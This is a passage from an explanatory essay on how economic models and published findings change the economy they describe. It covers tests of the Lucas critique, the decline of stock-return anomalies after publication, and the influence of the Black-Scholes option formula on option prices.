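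Estrella and Fuhrer first checked that policy had changed. They estimated the interest rate equation on data up to the third quarter of 1979 and used it to predict later rates. Its typical error roughly doubled. Formal tests for a break gave mixed results, but the larger errors and the Federal Reserve's known actions are together reasonable evidence of a change. Next, they let the interest rate equation differ before and after 1979 and tested whether the equations for inflation and output had changed too.

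The tests found less evidence of change in the backward-looking model than in the forward-looking ones, the reverse of what a reader of Lucas might expect. The backward-looking model had a p-value of 0.35, meaning that if its equations had stayed the same, a difference at least as large as the one in the data would arise by chance about 35 per cent of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model, the p-value was far below one in a billion. A version that allowed for persistent random shocks also failed the test, with a p-value of 0.0015, though this rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer corrected for the small sample.

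The backward-looking model was not perfectly stable. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date, instead of at a date chosen in advance, they found one in 1983, with a p-value of about 0.02. But the forward-looking models did much worse.

This is strong evidence against those forward-looking models but much weaker evidence against Lucas. The simplest one fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation, even in the years used to estimate it. Its instability came entirely from shifts in the average levels of inflation and output. A model can include expectations and still be wrong about how people form them or act on them. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that the critique is a hypothesis to test on each model, and that economists cannot tell whether a model passes from how its equations were derived.

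### Why the old equations look stable

Rudebusch asked what such tests would find if Lucas were right. He simulated economies in which people have rational expectations and learn of any new policy rule at once, so the critique is true by construction. In each simulation, the central bank follows one rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120. The rules resemble those researchers had estimated for the Federal Reserve before and after about 1980. Rudebusch then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data and tested them for a break.

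The standard test for a break, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares how well one equation fits the whole period with how well two separate equations fit the two halves. Rudebusch set the test to give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. In simulated economies where behaviour had changed, it found a break in about 6 per cent of cases in a typical set of 5,000 simulations, and in at most 16 per cent in any set, even though Rudebusch gave it the exact date of the change. Economists who find no break in real data therefore learn very little about whether Lucas was right.

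The test found so little because the policy changes had only small effects on the relationships it examined. In one simple version of the model, Rudebusch had the central bank raise the interest rate by 2.5 points, instead of 1.1, for each extra point of inflation. In a modestly forward-looking economy, the coefficient linking output to its own past fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. In an extremely forward-looking one, which Rudebusch considers unrealistic, it fell from 0.65 to 0.43. Interest rates had a fairly weak effect on spending, so even a large change in the central bank's rule changed people's prospects only slightly. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the strength of that effect, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

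These results explain how the critique can be correct in theory but unimportant for many ordinary policy changes. The coefficient in the Phillips curve example tripled because everyone in the example looked only at the future and the persistence of inflation changed greatly. Rudebusch adds that a backward-looking model may still fail if a government tries a policy outside past experience.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the usual test, the Chow test, is also at fault. It assumes that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the break, but a new policy can change the size of the errors as well as the coefficients.

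Lubik and Surico simulate a 1970s central bank that responds weakly to inflation. Rudebusch had raised some of the estimated responses above 1, because the simulated economies would otherwise have been unstable, but Lubik and Surico kept the response at 0.4. Suppose people in such an economy begin to expect one more percentage point of inflation, and the central bank raises the interest rate by only 0.4 points. Borrowing is now 0.6 points cheaper after allowing for inflation, so people spend more and prices rise, as they expected. More than one expectation can come true, as in a bank run. The central bank removes these extra equilibria if it raises rates by more than the rise in inflation.

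In the simulations, this change of policy cut the typical error in the inflation equation from 1.55 to 0.65. The Chow test compares any change in the coefficients with the average size of the errors over the whole period. The large errors of the first half raise that average, so a change that would stand out against the smaller errors of the second half looks like chance. The Chow test detected the change in the inflation equation in only 9 per cent of simulations, while a test that allows for unequal errors detected it in 45 per cent. For the output equation, the rates were 3 and 17 per cent.

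Lubik and Surico then applied both kinds of test to US data from 1960 to 2005. The Chow test found no break in the equations for inflation and output, but the corrected test found one in each. The estimated break dates were 1980 for the policy rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

This is the best statistical evidence for the critique among these studies, and the order of the dates fits it well. But other things may have changed in the early 1980s. Smaller shocks to the economy, for example, would also have shrunk the errors. Lubik and Surico reply that in their simulations, smaller shocks alone left inflation as persistent as before, whereas a change of policy more than halved its persistence, as in the US data. Their argument is persuasive if their model is roughly right, a condition they acknowledge.

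Rudebusch's paper and Lubik and Surico's reach different conclusions, but both find that a moderate change of policy is hard to detect in a few decades of data. They differ mainly over how large the 1979 change was. A central bank makes a very large change when it stops tolerating self-fulfilling inflation.

### Models built on tastes and technology

Lucas's remedy was to estimate structural parameters, such as people's tastes and firms' technology, which are supposed to stay the same when policy changes. In the worked example, the economist would estimate the 5 and the 0.5 in the original equation and work out expected inflation separately for each policy. The economist would then correctly predict 5 per cent unemployment for a lasting inflation rate of 6 per cent.

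Economists built this idea into dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks now use. In these models, households decide how much to work and spend, and firms decide what to produce and charge, based on rational expectations about the future. The modeller adds random shocks and a policy rule, and can then change the rule while holding tastes and technology fixed.

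In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado tested whether supposedly fixed parameters stay constant over time. Hurtado estimated a standard model, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007, on successive 20-year windows of US data from 1948 to 2011. Most of the parameters drifted. Capital's share in production, which should reflect technology, ranged from 0.14 to 0.24. The responsiveness of labour supply to wages, which should reflect how much people value their free time, ranged from 0.34 to 2.30.

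Hurtado then imagined policymakers who had this model in the late 1960s and updated it every year. With data up to 1967, they would have concluded that a cut in interest rates raised output about twice as much as inflation in the first year. By 1973, after a period of expansionary policy, they would have put the two effects at about the same size. An old-fashioned Phillips curve, estimated on the same data, deteriorated in a similar way. The modern model would have had the advantage of ruling out a permanent trade-off, but that might not have mattered to policymakers hoping for a short boom.

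The drift may occur because tastes and technology change, or because the model is wrong in a way that makes its parameters depend on policy. Many DSGE models treat all households as one average household. Suppose half of a country's households spend 90 per cent of any extra income and the rest spend 10 per cent. If both groups receive equal shares of a tax cut, the average household appears to spend 50 per cent. If a new government gives three-quarters of the cut to the first group, the average rises to 70 per cent. An economist using the model would wrongly conclude that the household's taste for spending had changed. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide demonstrated this kind of error in 2011, using simulated data from an economy of unequal households.

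A similar problem affects prices. Many of these models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices each quarter. But a shop that reprices once a year when inflation is 2 per cent will probably reprice more often when it is 20 per cent, so the share probably depends on policy.

Hurtado does not claim to have proved that policy caused the drift. The rolling windows are an illustration, not a formal test, and many other things happened in the early 1970s. Still, the estimates changed just when policymakers would have most needed them to be stable. To call a parameter structural is to predict that it will stay the same when policy changes, and that prediction looks doubtful for several parameters in this model.

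### Comparing policies without a full model

If economists can trust neither the old equations nor the structural models, they might try to learn from unexpected policy changes. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) show how to use the measured effects of such changes to predict the effects of a new policy rule, without specifying people's tastes or firms' technology.

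Suppose a rise in oil prices pushes up inflation, and the central bank normally responds by raising interest rates by 1 point for two years. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had left rates alone. The economist has also measured the effects of two kinds of surprise: a rise in rates this year, and an announcement this year that rates will rise next year. With invented figures, and everything measured as a change from normal:

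| Event | Interest rate, years 1 and 2 | Inflation, years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shock with the bank's usual response | +1, +1 | +2, +1 |
| Surprise rise this year only | +1, 0 | −0.4, −0.2 |
| Rise next year, announced this year | 0, +1 | −0.3, −0.4 |
| Oil shock with no response from the bank | 0, 0 | +2.7, +1.6 |

The two surprises together produce the same path of interest rates as the bank's usual response. Subtracting their effects from the first row gives the last row. If the bank had followed a rule of not responding to oil, inflation would have been 2.7 points higher than normal in the first year.

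The announced rise matters because it changes what people expect in the first year. An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only the first kind of surprise, repeated each year. In the example, it would cancel this year's rise with one surprise cut and next year's rise with another. The answer for the first year would be 2.4 instead of 2.7, because during that year people would still expect rates to go up in the next. McKay and Wolf avoid this mistake, which Lucas warned of, by having people expect the new path of interest rates from the start.

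The proof relies on two main assumptions. One is that people care about the current and expected path of the interest rate, not the reason for it. A firm that expects rates of 5 per cent for two years must behave the same way whether those rates come from a rule or from a series of surprises. Many standard models satisfy this assumption. It fails if people draw information from the central bank's decisions, for example if firms conclude from a rate cut that the bank knows of a coming recession.

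The other assumption is that effects are proportional. A rise of 2 points has twice the effect of a rise of 1 point, a cut has the opposite effect to a rise, and the effects do not depend on the state of the economy. This is reasonable for small adjustments to how a central bank responds to shocks, but McKay and Wolf warn that it is much less suitable for a change in the inflation target. Their method would therefore not have been a safe guide for the government in the Phillips curve example, which wanted to raise average inflation from 2 to 6 per cent.

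A perfect prediction also requires knowing the effects of surprises about interest rates at every future date, and researchers have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf take two well-known sets of US monetary surprises, one with a brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect, and look for the combination that comes closest to the new rule. For a shock to investment, they could closely imitate several alternative rules, including a target for nominal GDP, but not a fixed interest rate.

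In *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, Fujiwara and Pagan (2024) accept the proof but doubt that economists can obtain the measurements it needs. In a simple economy, the data might consist of inflation and the interest rate, while the shocks include an oil shock, a surprise change in rates and an announcement about future rates. Economists cannot recover three shocks from two series without further assumptions. They can bring in outside evidence, such as price movements in financial markets on the day of an announcement, but must then assume that it captures the right shock. Fujiwara and Pagan re-estimated the response of inflation to one of the two sets of surprises in three ways and got quite different answers.

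They also show how misleading an approximation can be. In one of their examples, an exact answer requires six kinds of policy surprise. The true effect on inflation under the new rule is 0.49 in the first period and 0.23 in the second. With only two kinds, the method gives 0.24 and −0.22, so the second figure has the wrong sign.

McKay and Wolf partly solve the problem of separating the shocks. They don't need to know whether a surprise was about present or future rates, as long as it came from policy and they can measure the path of rates that followed and its effects. They can also check how closely their combination of surprises matches the new rule, though a close match in interest rates does not guarantee an accurate figure for inflation.

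Fujiwara and Pagan also object that monetary policy may work through more than interest rates. A surprise announcement could damage confidence or restrict lending even if rates hardly move. When they add such an effect to their example, the method predicts a large fall in inflation where the correct answer is a rise. The example shows that economists who want to avoid modelling how people make decisions must still assume which parts of a policy people respond to. It does not show how large the error would be in practice, because Fujiwara and Pagan chose the strength of the effect.

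## What happens to stock market patterns after they are published

Economists often publish stock market regularities that readers can profit from. For instance, if the shares of small companies have returned more than those of large ones, an investor who reads about it can buy small companies' shares the same day. Economists call a pattern in stock returns an anomaly if standard theory does not explain it and investors could trade on it. Arbitrage is trading that profits from a mispricing and so tends to remove it.

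### How arbitrage removes a pattern

Suppose traders learn that a share that costs 100 today will rise by 7 per cent, to 107, on 1 June.

1. Some traders buy on 31 May, planning to sell for 107 the next day. They compete with each other until the price on 31 May is almost 107.
2. The jump now comes on 31 May, so other traders buy on 30 May, and the price rises then instead.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the price rises to about 107 as soon as enough traders know of the pattern.

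Because traders buy early, the share no longer jumps on 1 June. A public forecast of a 7 per cent rise that day is therefore self-defeating, while a forecast of no unusual rise comes true. Traders were still right that the share would be worth 107 in June, but their buying moved the price there sooner. If the date is months away, the price at first stays a little below 107, so that buyers earn a normal return while they wait.

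Most anomalies have no set date. They are differences in average return between groups of shares. For example, shares that have risen most over the past year have tended to do better over the following months than those that have fallen most, a pattern called momentum. To trade on it, an investor buys the recent winners and sells the recent losers short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. If the winners return 1.2 per cent in a month and the losers 0.6 per cent, this long-short portfolio earns 0.6 per cent, or 60 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

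Arbitrage weakens such an anomaly by changing today's prices. A share that will be worth 110 in a year returns 10 per cent if it costs 100 now. If traders who know of the anomaly push its price up to 104, anyone who buys at that price earns only 5.8 per cent.

### Why arbitrage can stop short

Because trading costs money, an anomaly can remain visible in the data even when nobody can profit from it. If an anomaly earns 30 basis points a month and trading on it costs 20, traders will compete until it earns about 20 and then stop. Trading costs are highest for small companies, whose shares have a wider gap between the buying and selling price.

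Arbitrage is also risky. A trader may correctly believe that a share priced at 100 is worth only 80 and sell it short, but be down 30 if the price first rises to 130. Clients who see the loss may withdraw their money, which forces the trader to close the position before the price falls.

Finding mispriced shares is expensive too. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that this creates a paradox. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so, and the information would never get into prices.

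Their solution was that prices must stay wrong by enough to pay for the research. Suppose it costs each trader £1 million a year to research a group of companies. Mispricings in the companies' shares are worth £12 million a year in total, but each trader who exploits them moves prices closer to the correct level and reduces that total by £1 million. With six traders, £6 million is left, or £1 million each, which just covers the cost. If a seventh joined, the seven would share £5 million and all lose money, so the number of traders stays at six and half of the mispricing remains.

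Publishing research on an anomaly makes it cheaper for traders to learn about it. If a journal article cuts each trader's cost to £200,000, there is room for ten traders, and only £2 million of mispricing remains, just enough to cover their costs. By this reasoning, publication should shrink an anomaly but not remove it.

Some patterns should survive publication in full, because the higher return is a reward for risk. Investors will hold shares that do very badly in recessions only if those shares return more on average. Reading about the higher return gives investors no new reason to buy, since they already knew of the risk and wanted to be paid for it.

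### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication to compare three explanations for stock market anomalies. If an anomaly is a reward for risk, its return should not change after publication. If it is a mispricing, the return should fall once traders read about it. The third explanation is luck. If 100 researchers each test a worthless pattern by the usual 5 per cent standard, about five will find something to publish. A return due to luck should vanish as soon as the researcher's data end, whether or not anyone reads the paper.

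McLean and Pontiff collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies in peer-reviewed journals. For most of them, they bought the fifth of shares that the study predicted would do best and sold short the fifth that it predicted would do worst. They then compared the returns in three periods, using data up to 2013:

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original return |
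|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own data | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

(The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier return, so they differ slightly from what the raw averages imply.)

Few traders know of a result before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent fall in that period as the most that luck could explain. Luck should reduce the return by the same amount after publication, so they attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who read the research. They regard 32 points as a minimum because some traders see drafts before publication and may have caused part of the earlier fall. They could statistically reject both the possibility that returns did not fall and the possibility that returns fell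 to zero.

Returns fell gradually. In the first year after a study's data ended, they were as high as before, which is odd if luck was an important part of the original results. Monthly returns then dropped by more than 20 basis points and stayed at that level for the first two years after publication. In the third and fourth years, they were more than 40 basis points below their original level. These yearly figures are imprecise, but a delay is plausible, since some investors read a paper long after it comes out.

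Returns also fell further for predictors with higher original returns. This fits arbitrage, because traders should choose the most profitable anomalies first, but a very high return is also more likely to have been partly luck. After publication, returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that were small, hard to trade or especially volatile, which make arbitrage more expensive. This is stronger evidence for arbitrage, because there is no obvious reason why a reward for risk or a lucky result would depend on that expense.

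### Patterns found by a computer search

If readers of journals cause much of the decline, unpublished patterns should decline less. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, made such patterns mechanically by combining 242 figures, nearly all from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios. One ratio might be inventories divided by total assets, and another the past year's change in inventories divided by the previous year's assets.

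For each of about 200 published predictors, researchers searched for other ratios that would have predicted returns in the years the original study covered. They required a t-statistic above 2, so the average return had to be more than twice its standard error, which chance alone would seldom produce. About 6,000 ratios passed for each predictor. After the original data ended, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their return on average, and the ratios found by searching kept 51 per cent.

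Traders cannot have read about thousands of ratios that no journal had printed, so much of the decline may have happened without publication. But the ratios partly overlapped with published research. The strongest ones in data from 1963 to 1980 concerned companies' investment, borrowing, share issues and inventories, and journals later published anomalies on all of these. A trader who reads that companies with fast-growing assets do badly, and sells their shares short, will also weaken a data-mined ratio that picks out the same companies.

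Luck does not seem to explain the shared decline either. Chen and colleagues also searched through portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which should not predict returns. The portfolios that had done well in the past earned about nothing afterwards. By contrast, portfolios based on the accounting ratios with the strongest results from 1963 to 1980 earned as much on average from 1981 to 2004 as they had before. After 2004 they earned only 40 per cent as much. By then trading had become cheaper and information easier to get, but most of the published versions of these patterns had also appeared since the mid-1990s, so the timing is consistent with either publication or these market changes causing the decline.

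Chen and colleagues estimated that publication lowered the returns of published predictors by 21 per cent of their original level, on top of the fall when the original data ended. The standard error was 12 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 45 points. They did not adjust this estimate for the general fall in returns after 2004. When they did adjust for it, the decline at the end of the original data disappeared for most predictors.

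They also sorted the predictors by the explanation in the original papers. The 36 that researchers had explained as rewards for risk lost 71 per cent of their return, compared with 42 per cent for the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but returns on the 36 should not have fallen at all if the risk explanation was right. Either the researchers had mistaken mispricing for risk, or the rewards for risk were unstable.

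### Other countries

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, tested 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found that the United States was the only country where the anomalies' returns reliably declined after publication, even though investors elsewhere can read the same journals.

In an earlier draft from 2017, which covered 231 anomalies, Jacobs and Müller found that American returns fell by 36 per cent after the original data ended and by 60 per cent after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figures. Depending on how they pooled the other countries, the estimated change after publication ranged from a fall of 3 basis points a month to a rise of 16. Over the whole period, the average anomaly earned 49 basis points abroad and 58 in the United States. Researchers had found nearly all the anomalies in American data, so if they had been flukes, they should not have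 worked almost as well elsewhere.

To remove an anomaly, investors therefore have to trade on it with enough money, not just know about it. Jacobs and Müller think arbitrageurs did so mainly in the United States, where trading is easier. When Jacobs and Müller looked only at large companies in six big foreign markets, including Japan and Britain, the anomalies' returns fell by about a quarter after publication. This fits their explanation, but the fall was not statistically significant. Common measures of the cost and risk of arbitrage also differed little between the United States and other developed countries, so the contrast remains partly unexplained.

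Even in the United States, Jacobs and Müller found no detectable decline after publication when they used only data up to 2003. They suggest that hedge funds, which do much of this kind of trading, were still too small to have much effect. But their result also fits the possibility that most of the decline came from changes in trading in the 2000s that would have weakened the anomalies even without publication.

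### The decline since 2005

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published anomalies in the American market. They split the data at the end of 2005 and separately tested the effect of leaving out the smallest companies. The larger companies are those among the 3,000 biggest that also fall within the top 90 per cent of total market value. The table shows the median anomaly's return in basis points per month.

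| | Up to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 48 | 19 |
| Larger companies only | 26 | 7 |

Trading costs could easily wipe out the remaining return. Chen and Welch cite an earlier estimate that, net of these costs, the average anomaly lost about 1 basis point a month after 2005, even with small companies included. If that is right, the 19 basis points in the table roughly equal the cost of the trades needed to earn them, and traders have no reason to push the return lower.

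Among larger companies, even the anomalies that still seem to work may do so by chance. If 200 anomalies all had a true return of zero, their t-statistics would still have a variance of about 1. The actual variance after 2005 was 1.09. Chen and Welch used the small excess to estimate how much of each return was genuine. Their adjustment cut the best anomaly's return from 66 basis points a month to 6.

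These figures show how little an investor in larger companies could have gained from the published anomalies, but not how much publication contributed to the fall. Suppose a journal published one anomaly in 1995 and another in 2012, and cheaper trading cut the return on both from 48 to 19 basis points in 2006. Comparing the two periods would show a large fall that publication did not cause.

Trading became cheaper around this time. American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001, and computers took over much of the trading. Chen and Welch attribute the fall to both publication and these changes. The average for the years up to 2005 also includes most of the data in which researchers first found the anomalies, so any luck in the original results makes the later fall look larger.

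### Shares that join the S&P 500

A close real counterpart to the example of a 7 per cent rise on a known date occurs when a company joins the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Index funds hold the shares in the index, so they have to buy the new company's shares whatever they cost. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) finds that joining the index raised a share's price by 7.4 per cent more than the market in the 1990s, but by less than 1 per cent over the last decade studied. Meanwhile, the funds' purchases grew from almost nothing to more than 6 per cent of a company's shares, which should have made the effect larger.

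Greenwood and Sammon consider five possible causes in a 2022 version of the paper. One is that traders now guess which companies will join the index and buy before the announcement. The figures above start from the day before the announcement, so they exclude any earlier rise, just as the jump disappears from 1 June in the example. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. More of the rise now comes before the announcement, and the largest eligible company has become a better guess for the next addition, but traders still find it hard to predict exactly which company will join.

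Investors may also have become more willing to sell to index funds. Several banks have expanded the teams that trade around index changes. In the 1990s, about 15 per cent of trading in the month before and after a change took place on the day of the change, and by the 2010s this had risen to almost 30 per cent. Institutions' total holdings of a company's shares barely change when it joins an index, which suggests that other professional investors supply most of the shares the index funds need.

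Another cause, which has little to do with arbitrage, is that more than 80 per cent of new S&P 500 members now come from the S&P MidCap, an index of medium-sized companies, up from about 40 per cent in the 1990s. Funds that track the MidCap must sell these companies' shares when S&P 500 funds must buy them. In the late 2010s, shares of companies that moved up from the MidCap fell by 2.3 per cent on average, while those of other new members rose by 2.2 per cent.

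The last two possible explanations are cheaper trading and changes in the kind of company that joins the index. Both probably contributed, but Greenwood and Sammon find that neither is enough to explain why the index effect disappeared. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank by about 90% between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, but much of that happened before the effect disappeared.

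The index effect was about 3 per cent when economists first published evidence of it in 1986, and it more than doubled over the next decade. Traders could read about it, but index funds were growing faster than the supply of people willing to trade against them. According to Greenwood and Sammon, the effect became large enough to attract that trading only later. The publication date would therefore be a poor guide to when the effect disappeared.

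### Telling awareness apart from cheaper trading

A fall in an anomaly's returns is weak evidence that more traders know about it. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025), a study of stock-return forecasts, warns that a decline can be consistent with investors crowding into a strategy without showing that they did.

The warning in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* applies to the declines that McLean and Pontiff measured, but McLean and Pontiff have better evidence than those declines.

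One way to allow for cheaper trading is to compare published and unpublished anomalies in the same month. Suppose two anomalies each earned 60 basis points in 1990. By 2003 a journal has published one, which now earns 20, while the unpublished one earns 40. Cheaper trading can explain the 20 points that both have lost, and publication is a natural explanation for the further 20 that only the published one has lost.

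When McLean and Pontiff made this kind of comparison across all their predictors, returns were 17.9 basis points lower after the original data ended and 31 basis points lower after publication. The difference is about 23 per cent of the original return, so the 32 percentage points they attribute to readers looks too high to be a minimum. Jacobs and Müller also found that controlling for the month explained a substantial part, but not all, of the decline in American returns after publication.

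The comparison assumes that cheaper trading affects published and unpublished anomalies equally. That could be wrong if journals happened to publish anomalies in easily traded shares first, because cheaper trading might have weakened those anomalies first too.

McLean and Pontiff also looked for signs that people were trading on the research. After publication, trading volume in the relevant shares was 18.7 per cent higher, allowing for general changes over time. Short sellers also moved towards the shares that the research predicted would do badly. In the original data, short sales of these shares exceeded those of the predicted winners by 0.14 per cent of shares outstanding, and after publication the difference was about 0.46 per cent. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, because short selling was growing throughout the market and the estimate did not control for the date.

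Their most specific evidence is that an anomaly starts to rise and fall with a different group of anomalies once it is published. Before publication, an anomaly typically earned about an extra 0.75 per cent when other unpublished anomalies earned an extra 1 per cent, and it hardly moved with published ones. After publication, it moved by about 0.64 per cent with the published anomalies and by less than 0.1 per cent with the unpublished ones. This is what would happen if the same funds traded many published anomalies, since a fund that needs cash will sell out of all of them at once. Cheaper trading alone would not explain why an anomaly starts to move with published ones when a journal publishes it.

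Publication therefore probably caused part of the decline in the United States, though nobody has measured that part precisely. A cleaner test would require journals to delay randomly chosen papers, so that the published and unpublished anomalies differed only by chance, apart from publication itself.

The same difficulty arises with signals that language models find. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, and simulated trading on its answers. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that prices adjust faster as more investors use such models. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so more than half of the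 fall came too early for ChatGPT users to have caused it.

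## How option pricing theory changed option prices

Traders who act on a published anomaly usually weaken it, but when they act on a theory of what a price should be, they may bring the price closer to the theory. The best-known example is the Black-Scholes formula for the price of an option, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Robert C. Merton, a son of the sociologist who described the bank run, derived it more rigorously the same year.

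### What an option is worth

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. If the strike is 100 and the share trades at 115 when the call expires, the call is worth 15. If the share trades at 90, the call is worth nothing.

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 in a month, and traders can borrow without interest. A call with a strike of 100 will pay either 10 or nothing. A trader can get the same payments without the option:

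1. The trader borrows 45, adds 5 and buys half a share for 50.
2. If the share rises to 110, the half is worth 55. Repaying the loan leaves 10.
3. If the share falls to 90, the half is worth 45. Repaying the loan leaves nothing.

The option must therefore cost 5. At any other price, traders could make a guaranteed profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one. The option's price does not depend on how likely the share is to rise. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, reports that Scholes was amazed when the share's expected return did not appear in the equation.

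Black and Scholes dealt with a share price that moves continuously, so that the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares. Their price for a call is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share's return varies over a year. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below d.

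If the share price and strike are both 100, the option lasts one year, the interest rate is zero and volatility is 20 per cent, then d₁ is 0.1 and d₂ is −0.1. The price is 100 × 0.5398 − 100 × 0.4602, or about 7.97.

Suppose this option trades at 10. The formula gives that price only if volatility is about 25 per cent, a figure called the option's implied volatility. A trader who trusts the formula and expects volatility of 20 per cent sells the option for 10 and buys N(d₁) shares, about 0.54, as a hedge. Adjusting the hedge over the year should cost about 7.97, which leaves a profit of about 2. As more traders do this, their selling pushes the price down towards 7.97.

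The trader could be wrong about volatility, which nobody can observe in advance. Comparing two options on the same share is safer. If the formula is right, all options on a share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strikes. A trader can sell the option with the higher implied volatility and buy the one with the lower, without knowing which figure is correct.

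### The Chicago exchange

Before the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, Black and Scholes tested their formula on a broker's records from New York's small, informal options market. The formula fit only approximately, and sellers generally got more than it implied. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago were even further from the formula's values.

Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, reports much smaller errors for options on 30 companies' shares from 1976 to 1978. For pairs of options that differed only in their strikes, Rubinstein found the volatility that minimised the larger of the formula's two percentage errors. The remaining error was about 2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for options on the S&P 500 share index in 1986.

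These figures are hard to compare, because the two earlier tests did not use Rubinstein's measure and options on an index are a different product from options on single companies. The figures therefore do not show a steady improvement from 1973, and most of the narrowing that MacKenzie describes had happened by the late 1970s. Rubinstein found that the errors remaining in 1976 to 1978 were statistically significant, but saw no evidence that they were large enough to matter economically. These errors were hard to measure because an option's price could vary while the share's did not. For example, the same option on Polaroid shares traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50.

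*Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that option pricing theory succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not simply because it described price patterns that already existed.

Black sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices. Traders on the exchange used the sheets to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share, then sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones. This should have brought the options' implied volatilities closer together, as the formula predicted.

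The theory also helped to change the rules on borrowing. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow the full cost of a share, but a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, prohibited this. The authorities later let options traders on the exchange borrow the full cost of their hedges if their holdings were close to the number of shares the theory prescribed, so using the theory made this assumption true for them.

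### The 1987 crash and the skew

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones average of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. The formula assumes that a share's price moves continuously and that its returns, measured in logarithms, follow a bell curve. MacKenzie cites a calculation that, on this assumption, the day's fall in S&P 500 futures had a probability of 1 in 10^160. (These futures are contracts whose value depends on the index.)

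Rubinstein measured how well the formula fitted S&P 500 calls before and after the crash, comparing options with strikes about 9 per cent below and 9 per cent above the index:

| Year | Smallest possible error for the worse-fitting option |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1992, to August | 15.3% |

In 1986, the option with the lower strike had an implied volatility of about 18.5 per cent, and the one with the higher strike about 17 per cent. By 1992 the figures were roughly 19 and 12.5 per cent. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew. Puts with low strikes, which pay out in a crash, cost more than the formula predicts.

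Rubinstein suggested that the crash had left traders with "crash-o-phobia". Option sellers had good reason to fear another crash. Suppose the share price is 100, volatility is 20 per cent and the interest rate is zero. The formula's price for a one-year put with a strike of 90 is 3.59, and a seller should hedge by shorting about 0.27 of a share. If the share price suddenly drops to 80, the put is worth 12.91. The seller loses 9.32 on the put and gains only 5.31 on the hedge. The net loss of about 4 is more than the 3.59 the seller received, even though the seller followed the theory exactly. Sellers who expect such jumps should therefore charge more than the formula's price.

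### Four grades of performativity

The French sociologist Michel Callon argued in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy". By economics he meant practical work such as accounting and marketing as well as the academic discipline. The idea that people's use of economic theory affects the economy it describes became known as performativity. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" for remarks such as "I apologise", which carry out an action instead of reporting one.

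MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes four grades:

- Generic performativity: people in the economy use an aspect of economics, such as a theory or a set of data.
- Effective performativity: its use has an effect on the economy.
- Barnesian performativity: its use makes the economy more like the theory. MacKenzie named this after the sociologist Barry Barnes.
- Counterperformativity: its use makes the economy less like the theory.

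The price sheets clearly establish the first grade, but use of the theory alone proves little. In *MacKenzie's Engine*, Healy (2006) warns that the standard for performativity may be too low, because markets consist of what people do and economic theory can therefore easily become part of them.

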